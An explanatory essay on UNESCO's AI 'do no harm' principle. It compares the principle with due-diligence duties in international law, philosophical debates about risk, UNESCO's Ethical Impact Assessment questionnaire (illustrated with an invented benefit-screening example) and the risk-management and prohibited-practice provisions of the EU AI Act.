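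For states in general, the rule requires due care, or "due diligence" in legal terms, and does not guarantee that no harm will occur. The leading text is the *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) by the International Law Commission, the UN body of legal experts that develops and codifies international law. Article 3 requires a state to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm across borders "or at any event to minimize the risk thereof". According to the accompanying commentary, a state may fall back on minimizing the risk only if it cannot fully prevent the harm, and it must then reduce the possibility of harm to the lowest point.

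The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). But the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, treats the duty to prevent significant environmental harm as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

In its *Pulp Mills* judgment of 2010, the Court considered two mills that Uruguay had authorized on a river it shares with Argentina. It held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. The state must adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly. A state has not been diligent if it skips the environmental impact assessment for a project that may do significant harm across a border. The Court found that Uruguay had failed to inform and consult properly, but did not find that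 it had breached its duties to prevent pollution.

A state can thus break the procedural rules without causing the damage they are meant to prevent. In 2015, the Court found Costa Rica in breach for building a road along the San Juan River without an impact assessment, even though Nicaragua, on the other bank, had not proved significant harm. *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law, explains that failing to carry out an assessment can amount to a lack of due diligence, and that the duty to assess also exists independently. Similarly, a developer who never assesses a risky system fails the first part of UNESCO's two-part duty even if, by luck, nobody is harmed.

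The Court restated the position in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, quoting its earlier ruling that the duty to prevent genocide is an obligation "of conduct and not one of result". States must use all means reasonably available to them, but they do not have to succeed. In the genocide case, the Court found that Serbia had breached this duty at Srebrenica, although nobody had shown that it could have stopped the massacre. If "prevent" does not create an obligation of result even for genocide, "preclude" need not create one for AI.

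A more recent resolution by the Institut de Droit International (2025), an association of international lawyers, supports the same reading. It covers environmental harm in areas beyond any state's jurisdiction. One article uses the unqualified phrase "shall prevent harm", and the next provides that states perform this duty through due diligence.

### What "all appropriate measures" requires

Due diligence can be demanding. Under the articles of the International Law Commission and their commentary, a state has to:

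- find out which activities under its control carry a risk of significant harm, and keep looking as circumstances change
- require authorization before such an activity begins, based on an assessment of the possible harm
- pass laws that incorporate accepted international standards, and monitor whether operators obey them
- cooperate with the states likely to be affected
- end the authorization, where necessary, if the operator breaks its terms

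These duties continue for as long as the activity does. The commentary gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake. An AI system can likewise become dangerous when its developer updates the model or people begin to use it for something new.

The International Court of Justice stated that "the higher the probability and the seriousness of possible harm, the more demanding" the standard of care. It called the standard for climate change "stringent" because the science is well established and the harm grows with every increment of warming. Ultrahazardous activities, which rarely go wrong but may do grave damage when they do, call for much stricter policies and more vigorous enforcement. States must also actively look for the scientific information they need, so a state able to do the research has a weak excuse for not knowing the risks.

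Besson (2023), in *Due diligence in international law*, lists six factors that affect how much care a state must take: its knowledge of the risk, its capacity to act, its control over the source, the degree of risk, the severity of the possible harm, and the vulnerability of those it would affect. By analogy, a company that sells a chatbot to schools should take more care than one that sells the same chatbot to accountants, because children are easier to hurt. A large laboratory with hundreds of safety researchers should do more than a charity that has adapted an open model for its helpline, but the charity would still have to do what it can, just as poorer states are not exempt from the duty.

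Common practice does not settle how much care is enough. During the American Civil War, a British shipyard built the *Alabama*, a warship that raided Union shipping. In the arbitration that followed, Britain defined due diligence as the care that governments ordinarily use in their domestic affairs. The commentary on the 2001 articles notes that the tribunal was unhappy with this national standard, since Britain should have amended its laws if they were too weak. An AI company makes the same kind of argument when it defends its testing by pointing out that its competitors do no more.

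In the climate opinion, the Court also said that the standards that help define due diligence may come from non-binding norms as well as binding ones. If the same is true for AI, UNESCO's Recommendation could influence what a court expects of a careful government, even though no state has to follow it.

McIntyre warns in *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle* that the conduct a flexible standard requires can be uncertain in practice. An obligation of result would be much easier to apply, since one would only have to find out whether the harm occurred.

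### Does the no-harm rule carry over to AI?

Coco and Dias (2024) argue in *'Handle with Care'* that a state's duty to prevent harm from its territory applies to AI. International obligations are generally neutral about technology, so the duty holds whether the cause is a smelter or a machine-learning system. They rely on the no-harm rule and on a related principle from the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, under which a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts against the rights of other states. One of their examples is foreign actors using social media recommendation algorithms to spread false claims about an election. They propose measures including impact assessments, testing, continued oversight, human involvement and regulation. They find that most of the underlying duties are obligations of conduct, but that the duty to carry out an environmental impact assessment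 requires a result, because the assessment either exists or does not.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal obligation to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They derive it from the right to life and from precaution, the idea that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay action against a serious threat. The claim is ambitious because the legal content of precaution is disputed. Even so, the obligation they describe is one of conduct. A state would meet it by regulating properly, since it could hardly guarantee that every other state did the same.

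The analogy is closest for data centers. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers* applies the rules on transboundary harm to where data centers are sited, using 247 AI projects announced between 2018 and 2025. The 2001 articles cover physical consequences, which include data centers' emissions and water use. The International Law Commission left out harm that spreads through economic or social policy to keep the subject manageable.

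This limit is a serious obstacle for most of what AI systems do, because false news and discriminatory hiring do not physically cross a border as smoke does. Costa Rica holds that the duty also covers non-physical harm, such as disinformation campaigns and online incitement to violence. Roughly a dozen other states, including France, Germany and Japan, likewise treat due diligence in cyberspace as binding, but others regard it as voluntary or see too little state practice to support a binding rule.

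According to the commentary on the 2001 articles, a stockpile of explosives is covered because it might blow up by accident, but the possible use of the weapons in a war does not count as a consequence of storing them. This makes the articles hard to apply to AI, because much of the harm people fear from it also depends on what users decide to do. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, the developer and its home state both lose control of the model. The articles would require that state to regulate before publication, but would be of little use afterwards.

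The two duties also differ in whom they protect and how much harm triggers them. The no-harm rule covers only harm that crosses a border, so it would not protect Clara, whose own council's software wrongly refused her a housing allowance. It also applies only to "significant" harm, which must be more than detectable but need not be serious. According to the commentary, without such a threshold states would have obligations "in respect of virtually any activity". UNESCO's "any harm" has no threshold. The comparison with international law therefore helps explain what kind of duty UNESCO created, but it is a poor guide to when that duty applies.

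An obligation of conduct suits AI particularly well in one respect, because a breach is often easier to prove than causation. Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, notes that the inner workings of complex machine-learning models are hard to follow. Someone trying to prove that a system caused a particular harm may never find out why it behaved as it did, but may still be able to show that the developer ignored a test result or never ran the test. However, anyone seeking compensation will usually have to prove causation as well.

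### Why an absolute ban would forbid nearly everything

Suppose an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of harming somebody each time it runs, and people use it ten million times a year. It will harm about ten people a year on average. If the uses are independent, the probability that it harms nobody all year is about 1 in 22,000. An absolute ban on causing harm would effectively forbid releasing the system, as it would forbid selling cars, vaccines and ladders, because the developer would be almost certain to breach it.

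The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the general problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If people have a right not to suffer harm, how likely must a harm be before an act that risks it violates that right? A limit on expected harm, the size of the harm multiplied by its probability, would rule out almost every risk if it were set at the smallest harm that would violate a right if certain, because stealing even a penny violates a right. Part of Nozick's answer was that people could sometimes take risks if they compensated for the losses.

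*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) describes an extreme case of the problem. Anyone who drives to the supermarket slightly delays other traffic. Some of those drivers will conceive a child that day, and a delay of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilizes the egg, and so who is born. That person will cause some accidents and avert others, as will their descendants. Over the centuries, one shopping trip may therefore cause a great many deaths and prevent just as many, and nobody can foresee which deaths it will cause or prevent.

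If only total outcomes matter, these deaths cancel out in expectation. But most people who reject that view hold that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons for doing good or against merely allowing harm, so for them the deaths do not cancel. The arithmetic is the same as for the harm-averse doctor in Richens, Beard and Thompson's formula. If an act causes *n* deaths and prevents *n* others, its net benefit is zero, and the penalty for harm lowers its score to −λ*n*, where λ is the degree of harm aversion. The score is negative for any aversion to harm and gets worse as *n* grows, so the best policy would be to do as little as possible.

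MacAskill and Mogensen use the example of magic dice to show that this follows from ordinary convictions. Whoever rolls the dice gains a dollar and either saves a life or kills someone, and has no reason to expect one outcome more than the other. Most people would refuse to roll, yet driving to the supermarket appears to be much the same gamble. MacAskill and Mogensen regard the conclusion as absurd. They think it shows that something is wrong with the convictions that lead to it, and they do not recommend sitting still.

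MacAskill and Mogensen reject the reply that people are not responsible for effects they cannot foresee. They argue that "unforeseeable" would have to mean "too improbable to matter", and that no single probability can serve as the limit, because a risk small enough to ignore when one life is at stake may be far too large when a million are. This is a good objection to a fixed limit, and it supports the sliding scale in the 2001 articles, which cover both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disaster. It is a weaker objection to a due care standard, because a developer can take precautions against a one-in-a-million disaster that somebody has described, but cannot aim any precaution at the unknown great-grandchildren of a delayed driver.

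Another reply is that remote causes do not count as doing harm. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that nobody would say a mother's schoolteacher caused her child's birth, even if the child would not exist without the teacher. MacAskill and Mogensen offer a counterexample in which pressing a button on a magician's box of unknown machinery sets off millions of steps that end in the death of a person in the front row. Whoever pressed the button has surely killed that person. But the magician announces the result in advance, which weakens the example. Pressing the button is wrong because the presser knows somebody will die, whereas the shopper knows nothing comparable about any particular victim.

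Blaming whoever acts later in the chain does not help either. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a trader who sells weapons to a brutal dictator, knowing what they are for. The dictator will do the killing and could buy the weapons elsewhere, but the trader should still refuse the sale. By the same reasoning, a company that knows a customer wants its face recognition software to hunt down dissidents cannot say that only the customer does harm.

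MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to devote one's life to improving the very long-term future, so that the expected good is on the same scale as the unforeseeable harm. This would be an unhelpful guide to UNESCO's duty, because it would forbid a modest program that helps farmers identify plant diseases while allowing almost anything from a company that could plausibly claim to be saving humanity.

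The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a more practical answer in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He accepts that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but holds that other considerations can override it. Exposing a person to a risk is acceptable, on his account, if it belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Motorists endanger each other, but each gains from being allowed to drive, and on the whole they would rather keep this exchange than lose it. One has to justify the whole practice of driving, with its speed limits and insurance, rather than each journey separately. Hansson's criterion therefore doesn't forbid all risky activity, but it still requires even small risks to be justified as part of such a system.

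A fair exchange of risks and benefits is harder to achieve than it may sound. A self-driving taxi service in a rich district might send its cars through a poor one where nobody can afford a ride. The poor district's residents would bear part of the risk and get little in return, which would be unfair to them however safe the cars were on average.

### Can benefits to some justify harm to others?

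Courts usually handle such conflicts with a proportionality test. They ask whether a measure can achieve its aim, whether a less harmful measure would do as well, and whether the gain is worth the remaining harm. Karliuk (2023), in *Proportionality principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, proposes similar tests of suitability, necessity and desirability for conflicts between principles in AI ethics, and argues that some of these conflicts are false dichotomies. For example, accuracy and environmental protection seem to conflict if a developer considers only a huge model. If a much smaller model is just as accurate for the task, the huge one fails the necessity test, and the developer doesn't have to choose between the two principles.

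Karliuk sets the do-no-harm principle aside as related to proportionality but distinct from it, and says only that it can guide the balancing. The 2001 articles give priority to prevention, which suggests that a developer would first remove every harm that can reasonably be removed, and only then ask whether the benefits justify the remaining harm. The developer could not skip the first step by pointing to large benefits. When states worried that negotiating an "equitable balance of interests" would dilute the duty of due diligence, the International Law Commission's rapporteur replied that such negotiations only defined the duty in a mutually acceptable way.

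Weighing benefits against harms is easiest to defend when the same people face both. Suppose that software for reading breast scans finds more cancers early, but also more growths that would never have caused trouble, so some women have unnecessary surgery. Before the scan, no woman knows whether she will be helped or harmed, and each can reasonably want the software if the expected benefit is large enough. When a welfare office uses software to detect fraud, by contrast, the savings go mostly to taxpayers, while the false accusations fall entirely on people who claim benefits. A large total saving does not make this fair to a claimant who is wrongly accused and loses her rent money.

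Even a benefit that everyone can expect to share may not be enough to justify harm. In a case that MacAskill and Mogensen adapt from the philosopher Frances Kamm, a town considers buying an ambulance with an on-board AI. The AI will run over a pedestrian if braking would lead to the deaths of more than one patient on board. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance improves everybody's chances of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong for the town to use it, just as it would be wrong for a human driver to kill one person to save five. They think the ambulance would be just as objectionable if the law required every vehicle to drive itself, so their objection doesn't depend on the AI standing in for a human driver who must obey the same rules.

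An ordinary ambulance service also improves everybody's chances, and over the decades its vehicles will almost certainly kill somebody in an accident. Few people would abolish it for that reason. But its drivers try to avoid every pedestrian, whereas the town's AI has instructions to hit one. A duty of due care can be compatible with deaths that occur despite a real effort to prevent them, but it is much harder to reconcile with a system whose designers have decided in advance whom to sacrifice.

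UNESCO's text rules out such trades only where they violate human rights or involve one of the banned uses. In other cases, the benefits can be weighed against the harm, but they do not compensate the injured person. The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss*, adopted in 2006, address who should bear the loss when harm occurs even though a state has fully complied with its duty of prevention. A hospital might likewise owe compensation to the man who had a heart attack in its waiting room, even if it took every reasonable precaution with its triage software.

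## How does UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment work?

UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is a questionnaire for finding the harms an AI system might do and deciding what to do about them. Ethical impact assessment is the first policy area in UNESCO's Recommendation. In the first part of the questionnaire, a project team answers scoping questions about the system's purpose and the people responsible for it. In the second, the team goes through UNESCO's principles and rates the possible harms. The questionnaire is voluntary, unlike the assessments that some laws require.

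### Who fills it in, and when

UNESCO wrote the questionnaire mainly for government officials who buy AI systems, because public purchasing is one of the main ways algorithms reach sensitive public services. Companies can use it too. Buyers have the most influence before they sign a contract, when officials can send the questions to all bidders, compare their answers when choosing a supplier, and write safeguards into the contract.

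Buyers often don't know how an AI system works, so UNESCO tells them to answer as much as they can and then consult the supplier. For example, a team that doesn't own the data and doesn't yet know what the system will look like can still describe the project and answer the questions on proportionality and do no harm. Bidders can fill in most of the rest. If the team supplies its own database of images, it can also answer most of the questions on privacy and some of those on fairness.

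Bidders have a reason to make their products look safe. UNESCO includes questions about who audits the system and whether the auditors have conflicts of interest, but it does not require anyone independent to check the answers. It encourages governments to publish the completed questionnaire, which at least gives outsiders a chance to find mistakes.

The team should start at the design stage, when it can easily choose something other than AI. It should revisit its answers during the purchase and at regular intervals once the system is in use. The effort should be proportionate to the project's scale, urgency and expected impacts. This is reasonable but slightly circular, since a team has to guess the impacts before it can decide how hard to look for them. Urgency is also a poor reason for a thinner assessment, because people in a hurry make more mistakes.

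### The scoping questions

The team begins by describing the system, its users, the problem it is meant to solve and how widely it will operate. It notes whether the system serves a critical function, such as law enforcement or medical care. It also states whether users can opt out of the system's output, challenge it or reverse it.

UNESCO next asks the team to list the outside models and data that the system depends on, along with the risk that comes with each. For example, a city's chatbot built on a ready-made language model may inherit biases from training data the city has never seen.

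The proportionality questions turn paragraph 26 of the Recommendation into four things for the team to explain:

- whether it considered ways of reaching the goal without an algorithm, and why it prefers AI
- whether it considered other AI methods, including simpler ones, and why it chose this one
- what limits it has placed on the project's scope
- how well the system has achieved its aim, if it is already in use

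Paragraph 26 also requires a method to have "rigorous scientific foundations". UNESCO's questionnaire quotes this condition without the word "scientific", and none of the four questions is about scientific evidence. An employer could therefore justify software that judges honesty from facial movements without having to show that it works. The later chapter on safety includes questions about testing, but by then the team has already justified its choice.

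Four do-no-harm questions follow. The team has to say:

- whether it intends the system for social scoring, whether others could adapt it for that purpose, and what safeguards there are against this
- the same for mass surveillance
- whether the expected impacts are hard or impossible to reverse, or could involve life and death decisions, as in sentencing or medical treatment
- whether the system could affect fundamental human rights

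These questions are much narrower than the principle they are named after. They come mostly from the special cases in paragraph 26, not from the sentence in paragraph 25 about precluding "any harm". A chatbot that gives people wrong advice about parking permits would raise no concern under these questions. The team has to deal with ordinary harms like this in the second part.

The questions about adaptation are the most useful of the four, because the police would have to explain what prevents cameras meant to find one missing child from being used to track everyone.

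Before moving on to the second part, the team should have established that the Recommendation does not prohibit the project, that the approach is proportionate, and that its plans for consulting people meet UNESCO's guidelines. This is the closest the questionnaire comes to a checkpoint that can stop a project. A project meant for social scoring should go no further. But UNESCO attaches no consequence to answering "yes" to the questions about irreversible effects and human rights, and the team does not have to name the person who will make the final decision in life-and-death cases. In the later chapter on human oversight, the team says whether anyone meaningfully reviews a decision before it takes effect.

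The remaining scoping questions are about people. The team names whoever has "ultimate decision-making authority" and lists who is responsible for each part of the work. This partly fills a gap in paragraph 25, which doesn't specify who should ensure that measures against harm exist. The team also identifies the groups that the system is likely to affect, including those with the least power to influence it, and explains how much difference their views will make.

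### How the team rates a harm

The seven chapters of the second part cover safety and security, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability, and public awareness of AI. Each starts with questions about existing safeguards, such as how the team would know if somebody had corrupted the training data, whether the system is less accurate for some groups, and how long it takes to correct a wrong decision.

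Each chapter then has one table for benefits and another for harms. In the second table, every possible harm has its own row, and the team rates it as follows:

| Factor | What the team judges | Levels |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How grave the harm is | Catastrophic, critical, serious, moderate/minor |
| Scope: impacted parties | Whom it affects | Primary, secondary, unexpected/unintended |
| Scope: timescale | How long it lasts | Short-term, medium-term, long-term, intergenerational |
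| Remediability | How easily people can recover | Very low, low, medium, high |
| Likelihood | How probable it is | Low, medium, high, very high |

Catastrophic harms include death, irreversible injury and loss of liberty. A critical harm does significant and lasting damage to things such as people's dignity, autonomy or health, while a serious harm damages them temporarily. Anything less is moderate or minor. The distinction between "critical" and "serious" therefore depends partly on how long the harm lasts, which the team also records under "timescale".

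Primary parties are the people directly involved with the system, such as patients whose scans it analyzes. The patients' families are secondary parties. UNESCO recommends using the "unexpected" category to brainstorm about extreme or unlikely scenarios, although a team cannot, strictly speaking, list people it does not expect to affect. UNESCO's guidance includes the number of people affected in scope, but the table has no levels for this, so the team has to write in the number.

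Remediability is very low if the victim may never recover. It is low if recovery is difficult and the effects last, as may happen with financial loss or worsening health. It is medium for harms such as stress and extra costs, and high for harms such as an hour spent correcting a form.

UNESCO defines remediability as how easily a victim can return to their situation "immediately prior to the impact". This is the temporal baseline, and it again gives the wrong result for Clara. She had no housing allowance immediately before the software refused her one, so returning her to that situation would give her nothing. A sensible team would ask how easily she could get the money she was entitled to.

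Some of the examples in UNESCO's tables are hazards rather than harms. Its example of a negative impact on safety is that "there is no way to detect data poisoning" (deliberate corruption of the training data). The harm would be whatever the corrupted system then did to somebody, and a team can hardly rate the gravity of that harm without knowing what it is.

### Where the severity factors come from

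Scale, scope and remediability together make up severity. UNESCO adapted them from the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), which set out what companies should do to respect human rights. In that document, the severity of a harm depends on its "scale, scope and irremediable character". UNESCO turned the last of these into a scale of remediability, so a "high" rating is favorable in that column but unfavorable in the next one, likelihood.

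Under the Guiding Principles, a company should address all the harm it does to human rights. If it can't do everything at once, it should start with the most severe harms and those that delay would make impossible to repair. For example, a factory that is poisoning a village's well and underpaying its cleaners should deal with the well first, but it still owes the cleaners their wages. The United Nations adds that severity here is relative to the other harms the company has found.

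Severity ratings were thus meant to rank harms, not to separate acceptable harms from unacceptable ones, which may explain why UNESCO's tables have no cut-off. But a public buyer has to decide whether to adopt the system at all, and a ranking of harms isn't enough for that decision.

A team also rates each benefit for significance, scope and likelihood. UNESCO provides no rule for weighing the table of benefits against the table of harms, and doesn't warn against doing so. A team could easily set a "very high" benefit against a "serious" harm and call the result a gain. The UN Guiding Principles reject a similar trade. A company may do good by supporting human rights, but this "does not offset a failure to respect human rights" in its operations.

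### What the team must say about measures

In the last column, the team explains how far its existing safeguards reduce the harm and what else it will need to do. It then describes:

- the extreme cases in which it would stop the system immediately
- the cases that would call for an investigation and redress, with a justified estimate of how long redress would take
- how it will guarantee that the harm does not happen again, which UNESCO requests only in the table for safety and security

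Stopping conditions are valuable because the team writes them before anything has gone wrong. Once a system is running, its managers will have spent money on it and may find reasons to wait for more evidence. A condition such as "we switch it off if it misses two cancers in a week" makes it harder for them to delay. But the team chooses its own conditions, and it could set the thresholds so high that they are never reached.

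The column also mixes prevention with repair. A team could fill every row with compensation schemes and still do nothing to preclude the harm. Even a guarantee of non-repetition, which the United Nations lists as a form of remedy, applies only after someone has been harmed.

### An invented example: screening benefit claims

Suppose a city buys a system to screen benefit claims from 100,000 eligible people a year. The system looks for signs that a claimant no longer qualifies and can stop a payment automatically, which it will sometimes do by mistake. The city and all the figures here are invented.

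The city could enter this harm in several chapters. A mistake is an "unwanted harm", which belongs under safety, but it may also concern fairness if the system makes more mistakes about some groups, or human oversight if no official checks its decisions. The choice has a practical consequence, because only the safety table includes the guarantee of non-repetition. The city chooses safety and fills in the row like this:

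| Column | The city's entry |
|---|---|
| Negative impact | The system wrongly stops an eligible person's payment |
| Scale | Serious: the claimant cannot pay for rent or food for several weeks |
| Impacted parties | Primary: claimants. Secondary: their children and landlords. Unexpected: food banks |
| Timescale | Short-term |
| Remediability | Medium: the city can repay the money, but not undo the stress |
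| Likelihood | Low |
| Existing safeguards | Claimants can appeal, which takes six weeks |
| Further measures | A caseworker must confirm each decision before a payment stops. Payments continue during an appeal |
| Immediate stop | Caseworkers reject more than one in ten of the system's decisions in any week |
| Investigation and redress | The city investigates every successful appeal and repays the claimant within two days |
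| Non-repetition | The city adds each mistake to its tests and installs no update that repeats it |

Several entries could easily have been different, though all of them look reasonable. If a claimant misses her rent and loses her home, the damage is lasting, so the scale would be rated critical and the remediability low. UNESCO acknowledges that severity ratings depend on the circumstances, the views of those affected and the "arbitrary judgement of project teams".

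Likelihood is even harder to rate, because UNESCO defines it as the probability that an impact will occur without specifying whether this means to one particular person or to anyone at all. Suppose the system wrongly stops the payments of one eligible person in 1,000. For any particular claimant, the harm is improbable, which is how UNESCO describes "low", the best rating. But across the city, it will happen to about 100 people a year, and the chance of a year without a single mistake is practically zero, which makes the likelihood "very high", the worst rating.

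The city could avoid the ambiguity by writing "one in 1,000 claimants, about 100 people a year" next to its rating, and UNESCO encourages teams to explain their ratings in detail. However, UNESCO's list of things to consider when rating likelihood consists of the interests of users and developers, national policies and laws, and how well users understand AI. The list is not meant to be complete, but it is strange that it omits the system's error rate. The city would also need evidence for its figure, and testing can show that an error rate is probably below some limit but not that it is zero.

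The lowest likelihood on the scale is "low", so a team cannot record that a harm is impossible. If the city removed the system's power to stop payments, it could only delete the row or leave the likelihood at "low". The scale fits a duty of due care better than an absolute ban on harm, because a team using it could never show that it had met the ban.

The table also has no place for residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. Having a caseworker confirm each decision might prevent most of the mistakes, or very few if caseworkers are busy and usually accept the computer's output. The city rates the likelihood before it describes its measures and doesn't have to rate the harm again afterwards, so a reader can't tell whether "low" refers to the system with the caseworkers or without them.

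### No rule for combining the ratings

The city's completed tables contain many ratings such as "serious", "medium" and "low". UNESCO does not explain how to combine these into an overall level of risk, and it sets no level at which a city must abandon a project. A team could rate a harm as catastrophic, very likely and beyond remedy, describe some safeguards, and buy the system anyway without breaking any instruction for filling in the tables, though this would go against the spirit of the exercise.

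UNESCO had a model with such a rule. It adapted its scales of gravity and remediability from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021), in *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, a proposal that the institute prepared for the Council of Europe, describe gravity in almost the same words. But they also give each level a score and add the scores up:

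> risk index = gravity + number of people affected + likelihood

Gravity is scored from 1 for a minor harm to 4 for a catastrophic one. The number of people affected adds 0.5 for up to 10,000, 1 for up to 100,000, 1.5 for up to a million and 2 for more. Likelihood is scored from 1 for "unlikely" to 4 for "very likely". The team can also give a zero if it can claim with certainty that a risk does not apply. A total of 5 or less means low risk, 5.5 or 6 moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 high, and 8 or more very high.

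Risk is more commonly calculated by multiplying severity by likelihood. Leslie and colleagues add the scores instead because the levels are roughly logarithmic. Each step up represents a multiplication, as with earthquake magnitudes, so adding the scores has roughly the same effect as multiplying the original quantities.

The index uses the worst case for gravity. For the benefits system, this could be a claimant losing her home, a critical harm that scores 3. The 100,000 people add 1. If the city rates the harm "unlikely", the total is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, a low risk. If it rates the harm "very likely", because somebody is bound to suffer it, the total is 3 + 1 + 4 = 8, a very high risk. The index makes the result look more exact, but the ambiguity in the likelihood rating remains.

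Fixed scores can also produce odd rankings. A catastrophic but unlikely harm from a system that affects up to 10,000 people scores 5.5 (moderate), while a very likely minor harm from a system that affects over a million people scores 7 (high). That order might be right if "unlikely" means one in a billion, but not if it means one in 20, and the scale doesn't distinguish between the two probabilities.

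Because such scores are coarse, Leslie and his co-authors use the index only for early screening, to decide how much scrutiny and consultation a project needs. In the full impact assessment, the team ranks harms without considering likelihood, or considers it only after severity. Even a score of 8 does not stop a project automatically. The team must consult experts and the people affected on whether the risk can be reduced enough or is unacceptable.

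Their framework does include a firmer barrier: some answers count as "prohibitive" risk factors, for which the team should take preventive action before continuing. For instance, a team must stop if it cannot establish that its system has a legal basis. UNESCO's questionnaire has a comparable barrier only for uses the Recommendation already bans. If the benefits office wants a limit on how many wrongly stopped payments it will tolerate, it has to set one itself, preferably before it sees the supplier's results.

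## How do laws and standards decide how much risk may remain?

A city that relies on UNESCO's questionnaire has to set its own limit on wrongly stopped payments. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the company that supplies the software will have to set such limits before it tests the system. The Act requires the supplier to reduce the risk until what remains is "judged to be acceptable", but it does not require the supplier to preclude harm.

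The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few uses, imposes detailed requirements on "high-risk" uses, and has few or no rules for the rest. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan or a public benefit. Most of the requirements apply to the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and some apply to the deployer, the organization that uses it. In the benefits example, the supplier is the provider and the city is the deployer.

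### Article 9, step by step

Article 9 obliges the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, which has the text as amended to 27 July 2026, the provider must:

1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended
2. estimate and evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse
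3. evaluate any other risks that emerge from data collected once the system is on the market
4. adopt measures to deal with the risks

Misuse is reasonably foreseeable if it results from ordinary human behavior. For example, the supplier may intend caseworkers to read every file before they stop a payment, but it can foresee that busy ones will click "confirm" without reading.

The drafting is unclear about whether a provider must act on the risks of misuse. The fourth step refers only to the risks found in the first, so a provider might conclude that it only has to study misuse. A later paragraph suggests otherwise, because it calls for the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks identified and evaluated under the whole procedure, including those of misuse.

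That paragraph also sets an order for preventive measures. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through the system's design, as far as technically feasible. It should then add controls, where appropriate, for the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

The best design measure for the benefits system might be to remove its power to stop payments, so that it could only flag claims for a caseworker. A control could shut the system down automatically if it flags far more claims than usual. The supplier could also tell the city which kinds of claim the system often gets wrong. Safety engineers have long considered design first for machinery, then controls, then warnings, because a safe design still protects people when nobody reads a warning or acts on it. UNESCO's tables don't set an order, so a team can write down a training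 course without first considering a redesign.

Before selling the system, the provider must test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The benefits supplier might decide in advance that the system may wrongly stop the payments of at most one eligible claimant in 1,000. As with UNESCO's stopping conditions, setting the limit in advance makes it harder to excuse a bad result later. However, the Act requires only that thresholds be appropriate to the system's purpose, so a lenient supplier could choose one in 100.

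Finally, the residual risk must be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The system must be judged as a whole because small risks add up. If a system had ten independent faults, each of which wrongly stopped payments to one claimant in 1,000, it would harm almost one claimant in 100. A provider that cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level has to keep working on the system or abandon it.

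Article 9 does not specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In practice it will be the provider, which runs the whole process. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider also certifies its own compliance and needs no outside approval before the system goes on sale. Authorities can examine the paperwork later and order changes or a withdrawal. The provider must consider whether the system is likely to adversely affect children or other vulnerable groups, but Article 9 does not require it to ask them what risk they would accept.

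### Risks that Article 9 leaves out

Article 9 is much narrower than UNESCO's "any harm". It applies only to high-risk uses, so it does not cover a chatbot that gives wrong advice about parking permits. It covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a data center that dries out a river counts only if this threatens people's health, safety or rights. The first step also covers only risks that are known or reasonably foreseeable.

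Article 9 also excludes risks that the provider can't reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. Suppose the city uses the money it saves on caseworkers to close its advice center, and elderly claimants no longer get help with their forms. The supplier can't prevent that by these means, so Article 9 doesn't require it to. This is reasonable, since the city made the decision.

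Taken literally, though, the exclusion would put a grave risk that nobody could reduce outside Article 9, and the provider would not have to judge whether that risk was acceptable. A provider could therefore benefit from showing that it could do nothing about a risk. This probably won't happen often, because a provider can almost always supply some useful information, such as a warning not to use the system for disability claims, and a risk that a warning could reduce remains within the article.

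### The uses that Article 5 bans

For the worst uses, the Act does not allow any weighing of residual risk. The Commission counts nine practices banned under Article 5:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- assessing or predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of the internet or security footage to build face recognition databases
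- emotion recognition at work and in education
- using biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
- real-time biometric identification by police in public places
- generating intimate images of people without their consent, or material showing child sexual abuse

The EU AI Act and UNESCO both rule out social scoring. UNESCO also rules out mass surveillance, which the Act does not ban by name, although its bans on scraping faces and on live identification by police cover parts of it. The police ban has exceptions, including one for a targeted search for a missing person. Using forty cameras to search for a lost child in a railway station could therefore be lawful if a court or an independent authority approved the search.

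The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the ban on intimate images and abuse material. This ban is unusual because it includes a duty of due care. A company may not sell a system intended for making such material. It also may not sell a general image generator if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it. The safeguards must also let the company correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

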